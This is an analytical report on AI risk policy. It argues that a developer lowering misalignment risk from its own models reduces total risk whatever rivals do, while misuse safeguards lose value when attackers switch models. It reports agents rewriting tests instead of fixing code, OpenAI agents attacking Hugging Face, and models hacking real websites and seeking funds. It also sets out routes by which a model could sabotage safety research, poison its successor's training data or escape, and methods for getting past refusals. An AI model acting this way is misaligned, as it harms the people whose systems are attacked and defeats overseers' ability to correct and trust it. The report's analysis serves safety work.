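# Why reducing misalignment risk from one's own models does not depend on rivals' restraint

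## What is the claim, and which risks does it compare?

Companies that build the most capable AI systems have made public safety promises, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release and holding it back if the tests find them. A common objection to these promises, when American or European companies make them, is that they achieve nothing while Chinese developers don't make similar ones. On this view, if a dangerous model is going to exist anyway, the careful company gives up revenue and perhaps its technical lead without making the world safer.

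The reply separates the danger of a system its developer cannot control from the danger of criminal use. A developer that refuses to run such a system removes the danger that system would have created, whatever other developers do. But a filter against criminal use loses value once criminals can get a comparable model elsewhere.

Some facts support the objection. Only one Chinese frontier company had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises by leading developers, when Carnegie Endowment (2025) reviewed the signatories. The research firm SemiAnalysis later reviewed 857 models released since 2021 by nine leading Chinese companies. It found published safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have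 run other tests in private. But on 3 December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a risk policy that lists loss of control as one of four main risks, as Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports. It is too early to say how strictly DeepSeek will follow it.

Chinese labs are close behind the American leaders in capability. Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that dozens of Chinese companies are building competitive models.

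The reply applies to any rival, though, not only Chinese ones. The rival could be another American company, and a Chinese developer could excuse itself by making the same objection about OpenAI.

### The terms

Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with an AI model. For example, a fraudster might have a chatbot write a thousand convincing messages that appear to come from the victims' bank.

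An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims or takes actions that its developer did not intend and would not accept. For example, a programmer might ask an AI agent (a model that can act on a computer by itself) to make a program pass its tests, and the agent might rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program, a result that neither the programmer nor the agent's developer wanted.

Loss of control is the outcome in which people can no longer correct or stop a misaligned system, much as a computer worm can keep copying itself after its author wants to stop it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term only for cases where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. According to the report, this would require a system able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity.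 Experts disagree widely about the likelihood. Some consider such scenarios implausible, while others consider human extinction a credible outcome.

These risks can overlap. Bengio and colleagues point out that a person could deliberately build or instruct a system to escape human control, which would be both misuse and loss of control. The reply to the objection concerns the more common worry, that a system will go wrong even though its developer wanted it to behave well.

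Developers have two broad ways of responding to these risks, safeguards and restraint. A safeguard is a measure that lowers the chance of harm from a model, such as a filter on dangerous requests or a test that the model must pass before release. Restraint means delaying or declining to train, use or release a model because of its risks. Dario Amodei, who runs the American developer Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the potential for misuse depends on what safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. He writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

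The risks also depend on how a company makes its model available. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, or weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), of an open-weight model, so its developer gives up much of its control by releasing it. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that the filters DeepSeek runs on its own servers are not included with the downloaded weights, which is why DeepSeek plans to test such models without them. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. Barring theft, members of the public cannot misuse a model they have no access to, but a misaligned model can still do damage from inside the company.

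### Absolute and marginal risk

Much of the disagreement is about what to subtract when measuring a model's risk. Absolute risk is the whole chance of harm from a model, without subtracting the harm other models would cause anyway. Marginal risk is the harm a model adds to a stated baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several baselines in use: what people can do without the model, the models of an earlier year such as 2023, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model.

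The choice can determine the conclusion. In a made-up case, 1,000 people attempt a certain computer break-in. If they all use the company's new model with its safeguards removed, 90 succeed.

| Baseline | Successes at the baseline | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 80 |
| Models of 2023 | 30 | 60 |
| The company's previous model | 60 | 30 |
| A competitor's model already on sale | 85 | 5 |

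The new model is the same in every row, but it looks alarming compared with the first baseline and nearly harmless compared with the last. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which kind of baseline applies.

Marginal risk is useful because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, which makes their absolute probability very hard to estimate. Williams and colleagues consider comparison with a baseline generally sensible, but they object to the last row. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor has killed more passengers. Risk can also accumulate. If each new model adds only 5 to the risk from those already on sale, every release can pass while the total keeps climbing. The Frontier Model Forum, an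 association of large AI developers, calls this "risk creep". But the Forum also notes that a developer that holds to a fixed historical standard may fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards.

The objection about Chinese labs relies on the competitor baseline, a world that already contains rivals' models. From here on, "marginal risk" without a further label means risk above that baseline. Subtracting the baseline risk makes sense for break-ins, at least roughly. The 85 people who would have succeeded with the competitor's model are largely the same people who succeed with the new one, so refusing them achieves little. But the subtraction works only because an attacker can use one model in place of the other.

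### The argument in four steps

The reply denies that misaligned systems replace one another in this way.

1. A misaligned system can cause harm without any outside attacker.
2. A rival's system does not stand in for one's own as a cause of that harm.
3. So a developer that lowers its own risk lowers the total.
4. Misuse differs, because an attacker whom one model refuses can turn to another.

A model can cause harm without an attacker because training can instil the wrong aim. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. In a much more serious case in July 2026, roughly 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over six days. The evaluation group METR reconstructed the episode, and Washington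 Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the agents had been trying to get past a common hacking test. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The case shows how such harm can arise, but it was not a catastrophe, and Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the economic damage was minimal. OpenAI could have prevented the attack by containing its own agents better, whatever DeepSeek or Moonshot did that month.

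The blog post *marginal risk is bs* uses an analogy to argue that the risk from a rival's system does not replace the risk from one's own. A laboratory works on dangerous viruses so carelessly that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. It then learns of a second laboratory that is just as careless. The second laboratory's leaks add to the first's, so the world has two places where a pandemic could start.

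Williams and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI, arguing that if one risky model carries a 1% chance of a loss-of-control event, two such models could double that chance. A developer's own risk, *p*, is the chance that its system causes a catastrophe through misalignment, and the rival risk, *q*, is the same chance for a rival's system. If both are 1% and the two systems fail independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1.99%. Without the developer's system, it is 1%. The developer's marginal risk is therefore 0.99 percentage points, almost as large as its absolute risk of 1%. So when misalignment risks are small and independent, a developer can excuse almost none of its own risk by comparing it against a competitor baseline.

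The third step relies on an unstated condition, that *q* stays the same when *p* falls. A developer's caution might raise *q*, for instance by letting a more reckless company take the lead, and then lowering *p* would not necessarily lower the total.

Misuse differs from misalignment because an attacker who is refused by one model can switch to another. Hugging Face's engineers made such a switch as defenders, Defense One (2026) reports. They tried to use OpenAI's tools to understand how the agents had got in, ran into OpenAI's safeguards against misuse, and turned to a Chinese open-weight model instead. An intruder could do the same, and how much they would lose in capability depends on how far the available open models lag behind the closed ones.

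### Three meanings of "does not depend"

The claim that reducing misalignment risk does not depend on rivals' restraint can mean at least three things, and evidence may support some more than others.

On the most modest reading, the claim is that reducing the risk from one's own system reduces overall risk by some amount, whether or not rivals are careful. The four steps are meant to establish this, provided that the risk from rivals does not rise in response.

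The claim is much harder to defend in its stronger form, that the benefit stays equally large whatever rivals do. A reader commenting on *marginal risk is bs* imagined three developers, each with an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone and only a 10% chance of having aligned it by then, with the first to get there deciding everyone's fate. The chance of catastrophe is about 89%. With two developers it is still about 86%, so one developer's withdrawal lowers the risk by less than three percentage points. The reduction is small because another developer will probably cause the disaster anyway. The post concedes this in a footnote and adds that developers use similar technology, so their systems may well fail together.

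Size also matters to anyone who wants the total risk to be very low, not just lower. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than that lead, and so would probably require an international agreement.

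On the most demanding reading, the claim is that restraint is worthwhile regardless of what rivals do. The main worry is displacement, in which a careful developer slows down and a rival gains the lead, and with it more influence over the outcome. Amodei takes this worry seriously, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures affect the race so little that it is uncertain whether they help or hurt. Lifland wants AI research paused as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. But if negotiations fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race on, he advises resuming development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

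## Why does the value of a misuse safeguard depend on what other models can do?

Attackers can switch models, so the value of a misuse safeguard depends partly on what other developers offer and how soon they offer it.

### How switching works

Suppose a criminal asks the most capable model he knows of to help him break into a company's network, and it refuses. He might give up, keep trying to get around the refusal, or switch to another model, usually the most useful one that will help him and that he can afford and knows how to run. If he switches, the refusal has made him less dangerous only to the extent that the second model is less useful to him than the first would have been.

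In a made-up example, attackers succeed 10% of the time with a developer's model when it has no safeguard, and 1% of the time when it has one. If no other model is useful to them, the safeguard cuts their success rate by nine percentage points. Then a rival releases an unguarded model with which attackers succeed 8% of the time. If everyone switches to it, the safeguard has cut the success rate by only two points, from 10% to 8%. If 30% don't switch, because they haven't heard of the rival's model or can't get it to run, the overall success rate is 5.9%, since 70% of attackers succeed at the 8% rate and the rest at the 1% rate.

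Suppose attackers succeed at rate *u* with the developer's model unguarded, *g* with it guarded, and *r* with the rival's model, and a share *s* of them switch to the rival's model. The safeguard then lowers the overall success rate by (*u* − *g*) − *s*(*r* − *g*). The first term is the reduction if there were no rival, and the second is how much switching shrinks that reduction.

| Success rate with the rival's model | Share who switch | Success rate with the safeguard | Reduction from 10% |
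|---|---|---|---|
| No rival model | none | 1% | 9 points |
| 8% | 70% | 5.9% | 4.1 points |
| 8% | all | 8% | 2 points |
| 10% | all | 10% | 0 points |

The last row is the case that critics of Western safety promises have in mind, with an equally good unguarded model one download away.

The rival's restraint matters because the success rate would fall back to 1% if the rival guarded its model just as well. When all attackers are willing to switch models, the first developer's safeguard alone lowers the success rate by two percentage points. The rival's safeguard alone doesn't lower it at all, because attackers would use the first developer's model, which is better anyway. Together, the two safeguards lower the rate by nine points.

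The safeguard's value also depends on when the rival's model appears. Say attackers make 1,000 attempts a month, and the rival's model appears six months after the guarded one. For those six months the safeguard prevents 90 successful attacks a month, or 540 in all. After that, if all the attackers switch, it prevents 20 a month. Over the first year it prevents 660 attacks, compared with 240 if the rival's model had been there from the start.

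Attackers can usually still use older unguarded models, though. If the best of those gave them a 4% success rate, the safeguard would reduce their success rate by six percentage points during the first six months instead of nine.

### When attackers do not simply switch

In their October 2025 brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London non-profit, Williams and colleagues approach switching from the other side. They ask when a company could weaken its safeguards to match a competitor's without making misuse more likely overall. Assuming the two models are equally capable, they give three conditions:

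- Awareness: attackers know about the competitor's risky model.
- Low switching costs: they can move to it with little friction.
- No complementarities: having both models gives them no advantage over having one.

They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely to hold. An attacker may pick a famous model over a more dangerous one he has never heard of. He may also find an open-weight model awkward to use, since running a large one takes powerful hardware and some technical skill.

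Both obstacles look weaker now than they did in October 2025. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai announced its open-weight model GLM-5.3 by publishing its scores on hacking tests, so would-be attackers could learn about its hacking ability from the news (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). A month earlier, researchers told Axios that restricted access, high costs and a lack of reasons to change tactics had kept many criminals away from AI, but that these barriers were starting to fall (*AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, 2026). Underground markets now sell AI-based hacking services, so buyers don't need to run a model themselves.

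Engineers at Hugging Face managed to switch to an open model, GLM-5.2 (GLM-5.3's predecessor), in the middle of the July attack. But hosting open models is their business, so an ordinary fraudster might find switching much harder.

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested how models can complement each other in misuse. They paired a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that didn't. The capable model did the difficult but harmless-looking work, and the weaker model did the easy but openly malicious work. The pairs produced insecure code, explicit images, hacking scripts and manipulative tweets at much higher rates than either model did alone.

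Those models are long out of date, and we can learn little about current models from the rates they reached, but the reasoning still applies. An attacker whose request is refused can still use the guarded model for innocent-looking work. In the made-up example, a rival's model that gives 8% by itself might give 9% with that extra help, and the safeguard would then be worth one point instead of two. It is also risky for a company to drop a safeguard just because a rival has none, since attackers could then combine two unguarded models with different strengths.

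To excuse itself in this way, a company must also know how capable the rival's model is and how well the rival protects it. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can find this out reliably. Developers struggle to evaluate even their own models, and they often have to rely on a competitor's public statements, which may be exaggerated. A company that overestimates the rival's model will wrongly conclude that its own safeguard is useless.

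### A release decision based on the comparison

OpenAI used this kind of reasoning when it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked before the release whether attackers could retrain the larger model to reach "High" capability in hacking or in biology and chemistry. (For biology, High means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.) It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. This second question is about marginal risk, because it compares the new model with existing open models.

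To answer them, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to build the most dangerous version of gpt-oss-120b they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They first trained a copy to refuse almost no unsafe requests, without making it less capable. They then trained it on biology, with access to a web browser, and separately on hacking competitions. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

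They compared the results with those of three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's own closed model o3. For the biology tests they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to represent the most that attackers could get out of a closed model by working around its safeguards, including by the method Jones and colleagues had studied.

In biology, the retrained model scored below o3 on every in-house test but one, where it was one point ahead. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though mostly by small margins, and had a clear lead only on a new troubleshooting test. It matched Kimi K2 on a test of unwritten laboratory knowledge and was slightly better than DeepSeek's model at spotting errors in protocols. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about three to five points above DeepSeek's model with browsing. In hacking,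 it scored below o3 on every test, and none of the models tested could get through a simulated network without hints.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was small, and OpenAI released the models partly on that basis. They compared the worst version of their own model with only the ordinary versions of everyone else's because, as they acknowledge, they could not retrain the Chinese models too. This imbalance strengthens their conclusion. A bigger limitation is that most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for the steps of a real attack.

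They also warn that a series of open releases could lead to risk creep. Once released, the gpt-oss models became part of the baseline against which the next developer would compare its own model.

### How far behind the unguarded models are

In the made-up example, the safeguard's value depends on how close the rival's 8% is to the guarded model's 10%. Several organisations now measure a similar gap for hacking. Most express it as a lag, meaning how many months earlier a closed model first reached the same level.

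*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that take a specialist with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The institute also tested models in simulated company networks, where an attack takes a long chain of steps. There GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. The institute had found that open models released between January and September 2025 lagged six to ten months behind closed ones.

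Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a similar result for GLM-5.2. CAISI judged the model's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at the research organisation Epoch AI, looked at the newer GLM-5.3.

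| Who measured | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and US models, hacking | about 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and US models, general ability | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

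The rows use different tests, so the differences between them can't be read as a trend. "Open" and "Chinese" are also different categories. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example, are open but not Chinese. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the open models' lag in general ability at about three months in October 2025, so on that measure they have not been catching up.

The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis, found that the lag was almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones, possibly in part because outside companies sometimes host the open models badly during private tests. But AISI thinks its own tests slightly underestimate the open models, since its testers made no special effort to get the best out of them. It also warns against applying its results beyond hacking.

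A lag in months is only loosely related to how much an attacker loses by switching models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports a joint test from July 2026, gives the clearest evidence of that loss. The testers turned off the American models' safeguards, so they measured something close to *u* and *r* in the formula. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, and the best American models got to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models completed it in six and seven of ten.

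If real break-ins resembled that network, refusing an attacker the best American model would have cut his chance of success from about two in three to one in ten, even if he switched to Kimi K3 the same day. On a harder test, which used 41 flaws in software that the Chrome browser relies on, the best American models achieved the most serious kind of exploit for an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none. The samples are small and the simulated network had no defenders, but the results suggest that a lag of a few months can mean a very large gap in success at the hardest tasks.

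On easier tasks there may be no gap. AISI compared costs on the short tasks that GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both solved every time, and found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. For work like that, an attacker loses nothing by switching to GLM-5.2, the open model, and might well choose it for its price even if Opus 4.6 had never refused him.

The measured gap can also vary by test. According to Z.ai's own figures, reported by Axios, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities but came third behind them at developing exploits. On Epoch AI's index, which combines several tests, it was six to seven months behind. A company could use these results to argue either that its safeguard still matters or that it no longer does.

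### What attackers used in 2026

Tests can establish what attackers would gain or lose by switching models, but there is less evidence about how many switch. Some seem to stay with guarded models. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, when capable open models were already available. It chose those accounts because it knew enough about what their users had done, so the number doesn't show what share of attackers stay. The safeguards also seem to have let misuse through, since these users had been using Claude for every stage of an attack in the standard industry classification.

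Some attackers use open models. According to Axios, researchers at the security company Dream found in August 2026 that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

The broadest account is *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a November 2026 blog post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using software that security professionals had written to test their own defences, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to commercial models without permission.

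Some criminals pay resellers for illegal access to closed commercial models, which would be odd if open models were as good for every purpose. Some buyers may just want convenience, but the trade is at least weak evidence that closed models still offer something extra. Developers also have to monitor who is using their models, and not only what they ask for, because a banned attacker can come back through a reseller.

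The NCSC says that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. So these attacks seem to be easy ones, for which open models are good enough and a stricter filter on the best closed model would have made little difference. The agency does not say how many of the attackers had first tried a guarded model, and we would need that number to estimate *s*.

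### What Mythos Preview's head start bought

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the best real example of a safeguard that gave defenders time. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help. Because Anthropic expected other models to reach the same level soon, it gave access only to trusted defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

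Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company withheld the weights for two weeks of safety testing with selected security partners, then released them. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic count GLM-5.3 among the similarly capable models they had been expecting. If so, the head start lasted between four and five months.

Anthropic also reports that, in simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in the comparison. But the main point doesn't depend on Anthropic's claims, because Z.ai has acknowledged that it can't control how people modify or use the model once they have the weights.

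Epoch AI's measurements suggest the head start may have been longer. Counting back six to seven months from GLM-5.3's launch gives January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If that is right, attackers with open models had still not caught up with Mythos Preview in August.

The delay depended on OpenAI's restraint as well as Anthropic's. AISI recorded one of its largest-ever jumps in hacking ability with Mythos Preview, and another with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same month. If OpenAI had offered GPT-5.5 without safeguards, attackers could have used it, and Anthropic's caution would have delayed them much less. As in the made-up example, the two safeguards were worth far more together than separately.

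Defenders' head start protects people only once someone fixes the vulnerabilities they find and users install the fixes. By September, software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months, and nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In early November, the head of the NCSC said that the project behind Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in Linux's core in a single month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Project Glasswing probably contributed, but other AI tools were also finding flaws, so it is hard to say how many of the fixes came from the head start.

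The NCSC reported later in November that AI-assisted attacks had begun to rise in September, just after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. The timing alone doesn't show that the end of the head start caused the rise, because the NCSC account doesn't name GLM-5.3 and the attackers were using old weaknesses that earlier open models could probably have exploited.

Z.ai opposes restricted access altogether. According to Baptista and Chen, it argues that small security teams and open-source maintainers should have advanced defensive tools, not only those selected by a few closed-model companies. It says its own models have found more than 2,400 security flaws. Hugging Face's trouble with American safeguards in July supports the argument, because the filters hindered the victim.

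However, an open release gives attackers and defenders the model on the same day, and defenders may need longer to make use of it. David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. If he is right, giving some defenders the model a few months early has some value, even though others are left out.

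The value of a delay also depends on the kind of misuse. A software flaw fixed during the delay stays fixed after attackers get a comparable model. Fraud has fewer such lasting fixes. Banks can improve their checks and warn customers, but many of the scams that a safeguard prevents may happen a few months later anyway. For biological weapons, a few months might be enough to stockpile some protective equipment, but hardly enough to develop and distribute a new vaccine.

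A rival without safeguards therefore reduces what a careful developer can achieve against misuse, but rarely to nothing. If open models stay about six months behind the frontier, the safeguard on any one model will lose much of its value after six months. But a developer that safeguards each new model at release can keep attackers about six months behind where they would otherwise be, as long as the other frontier companies safeguard theirs too.

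## Why does a developer's own misaligned model add risk whatever rivals do?

A developer's own misaligned model can do harm even if no outsider ever uses it and no rival has built anything like it, because it already runs on the company's computers, often with access to the company's code and data. Misuse, by contrast, requires an attacker, who can look for another model if one refuses.

### How harm can start inside the company

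Suppose a developer uses its current best model to write and edit thousands of training examples for the next one, but the current model's own training left it with an aim the developer didn't intend. It could slip in examples that teach its successor the same aim. It would need enough of them to change the successor's behaviour, and each would have to look ordinary enough to get past anyone checking the data. If that worked, the developer would have a more capable model with the wrong aim, and would probably trust it with more of the work.

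Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists this as one of eight routes to catastrophe. For each route, Anthropic judged how often Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, would have to misbehave and how hard the most difficult step would be.

| What the model might do | How often it would have to misbehave | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Do poor work on safety research across the board | Often | Low |
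| Sabotage a few important safety experiments | Rarely | High |
| Plant security holes for later models to use | Rarely | High |
| Corrupt the training data of later models | Moderately often | Moderate |
| Escape and operate on its own | Rarely | High |
| Keep running inside the company without permission | Moderately often | High |
| Sabotage research at other AI developers | Varies | Varies |
| Distort decisions in major governments | Often | Moderate |

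A misaligned model could do poor safety research by writing buggy code, making up data or drawing wrong conclusions slightly more often than its ability would explain. Each instance would be easy, but the model would have to keep doing this without arousing suspicion. Sabotaging a few experiments would take more skill, because the model would have to find results that the company was going to rely on and reverse them. The company might then, for example, trust a monitoring method that doesn't work.

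None of the eight is a catastrophe in itself. Anthropic prioritizes versions that would greatly increase the likelihood of a later global catastrophe, by roughly half or more. It expects a substantial share of the danger to come from its own use of its models. Models tend to get their most powerful access inside the company first, they can reach large amounts of computing power there, and sabotage there could do the most to change how AI develops.

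Anthropic contrasted this danger with misuse in a note to the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a set of voluntary safety rules. The misuse it had in mind, help with biological and similar weapons, required large numbers of people to get access to a model without safeguards. For a model that could do the job of an entry-level AI researcher, the danger came from the AI sabotaging the company from within, and generally didn't depend on anyone stealing the weights. Later that year, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), writing for Anthropic, likewise distinguished misuse by humans from risks that "initiate from the model's own behavior".

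The May 2025 note explained why it was acceptable for Anthropic to narrow one of its security standards, which would no longer require the company to stop sophisticated employees from stealing the weights. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still recommends protecting the weights even against leading states once AI can automate research. But it covers misalignment in a separate entry, and the measures recommended there all concern how a company handles its own models. They include limiting what the models can reach, reviewing their code, monitoring them and testing whether they deceive people.

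A company can't avoid this danger just by keeping a model private. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it. By August it had a stronger model, Model 2, that it didn't plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A hidden flaw in that model could still damage the company's research.

### How likely is it?

In February, Anthropic called this risk very low but not negligible. It had found no sign that Opus 4.6 consistently pursued dangerous goals, and it thought the model was bad at being subtle. People also took part in every critical piece of safety research, so Anthropic thought that even if the model deliberately did poor work, a given experiment or safeguard was unlikely to take more than four times as long. Catching just a handful of clear sabotage attempts could be enough to prevent a catastrophe, because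 the company could then restrict or remove the model, and most routes to catastrophe would take at least a few days to become irreversible.

Several of these reasons get weaker as models improve. Anthropic wrote in February that serious sabotage would be very unlikely if people closely reviewed everything a model did, but "highly plausible" if models worked like senior technical staff with very little oversight. How plausible would also depend on the models' goals and on how well the company monitored them. Models have since become more capable of doing that kind of work. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a review of the company's August report, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well they could substitute for Anthropic's researchers.

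In that August report, Anthropic kept the same eight routes but raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low". When it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic explained that it had become less certain after companies disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests, including some of its own. A review of 141,006 test runs found three in which its models had hacked real websites. US congressman Greg Casar's office asked in a follow-up letter how an Anthropic model had tried to obtain funds and how close it had come to succeeding.

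Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic hadn't noticed these incidents until an accident at OpenAI prompted it to look back through old runs. That is a problem for an argument that relies on catching the first few attempts. The incidents happened during tests, which Anthropic may have watched less closely than its research, but they show that its models could break into outside systems without the company knowing. No rival had to do anything for these incidents to happen.

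Mowshowitz also thinks the August report covers too little. Anthropic counts a computation inside a model as misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles the company trains into the model. This definition excludes honest mistakes, such as sloppy code, which the February report included when the stakes were high. Mowshowitz argues that most of the harm in the events leading to the Hugging Face attack was incidental to what OpenAI's agents were trying to do. If he is right, *p* is larger than Anthropic's rating suggests. But the extra danger would still come from the developer's own systems, and the developer could reduce it.

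### The arithmetic for independent risks

Suppose the developer's system causes a catastrophe with probability *p*, a rival's system causes one with probability *q*, and neither event makes the other more likely. The world gets through safely only if neither happens, which has probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). The total risk is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = *p* + *q* − *pq*.

Suppose the developer lowers *p* by *d*. The chance that its own system does no such harm rises from 1 − *p* to 1 − *p* + *d*. The chance that the world stays safe rises by *d*(1 − *q*), and the total risk falls by the same amount.

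The factor 1 − *q* appears because the developer's caution prevents a catastrophe only when the rival's system wouldn't have caused one anyway. For example, the developer might cut its own risk from 5% to 1%.

| Rival risk | Total risk before | Total risk after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 4.0 points |
| 10% | 14.5% | 10.9% | 3.6 points |
| 50% | 52.5% | 50.5% | 2.0 points |
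| 90% | 90.5% | 90.1% | 0.4 points |

The total falls in every row, and would fall for any rival risk below 100%. A higher rival risk only makes the reduction smaller. A developer facing a 90% rival risk still makes the world safer by being careful, but only a tenth as much as it would with no rival.

Each additional rival shrinks the benefit in the same way, multiplying it by another factor of 1 − *q*. With nine rivals, cutting the developer's own risk from 5% to 1% still lowers total risk by about 3.7 percentage points if each rival's risk is 1%, and by about 1.5 points if each rival's risk is 10%.

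By the same formula, the developer's marginal risk is *p*(1 − *q*). If *p* is 5% and *q* is 10%, accounting for the rival lowers the developer's risk only from 5% to 4.5%, whereas in the earlier example it lowered the count of successful break-ins from 90 to 5.

In February, Anthropic rated two risks "very low but not negligible": the risk its systems added to that from other developers, and the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had similar models and practices. (Anthropic calls the second "absolute" risk, but this report uses that term differently.) The formula helps explain how both could get the same rating. If five developers each had a risk of 0.1%, the industry's total would be about 0.5% and each company's marginal risk would be almost exactly 0.1%. Someone could reasonably call both figures very low. But the matching ratings are weak support for the formula, since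 the label is so broad.

The reductions in the table would differ if both systems shared a flaw, if the first system built decided the outcome for everyone, or if the developer's caution raised *q* by letting the rival take the lead.

Rivals' risk can also fall when a developer improves its own model. Other developers may use that model in their research, which is why Anthropic includes sabotage at other companies among its eight routes. Anthropic believed that other frontier developers would use Opus 4.6. If a flaw in such a model can spread to their work, fixing it lowers both *p* and *q*, and the total risk falls by more than the formula gives.

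### When two dangers are worse than their sum

The same formula applies to the two careless virus laboratories. If each has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month, the chance of a pandemic over a year is about 11% with one laboratory and about 21% with two. Closing either one nearly halves the risk, even if the other never improves.

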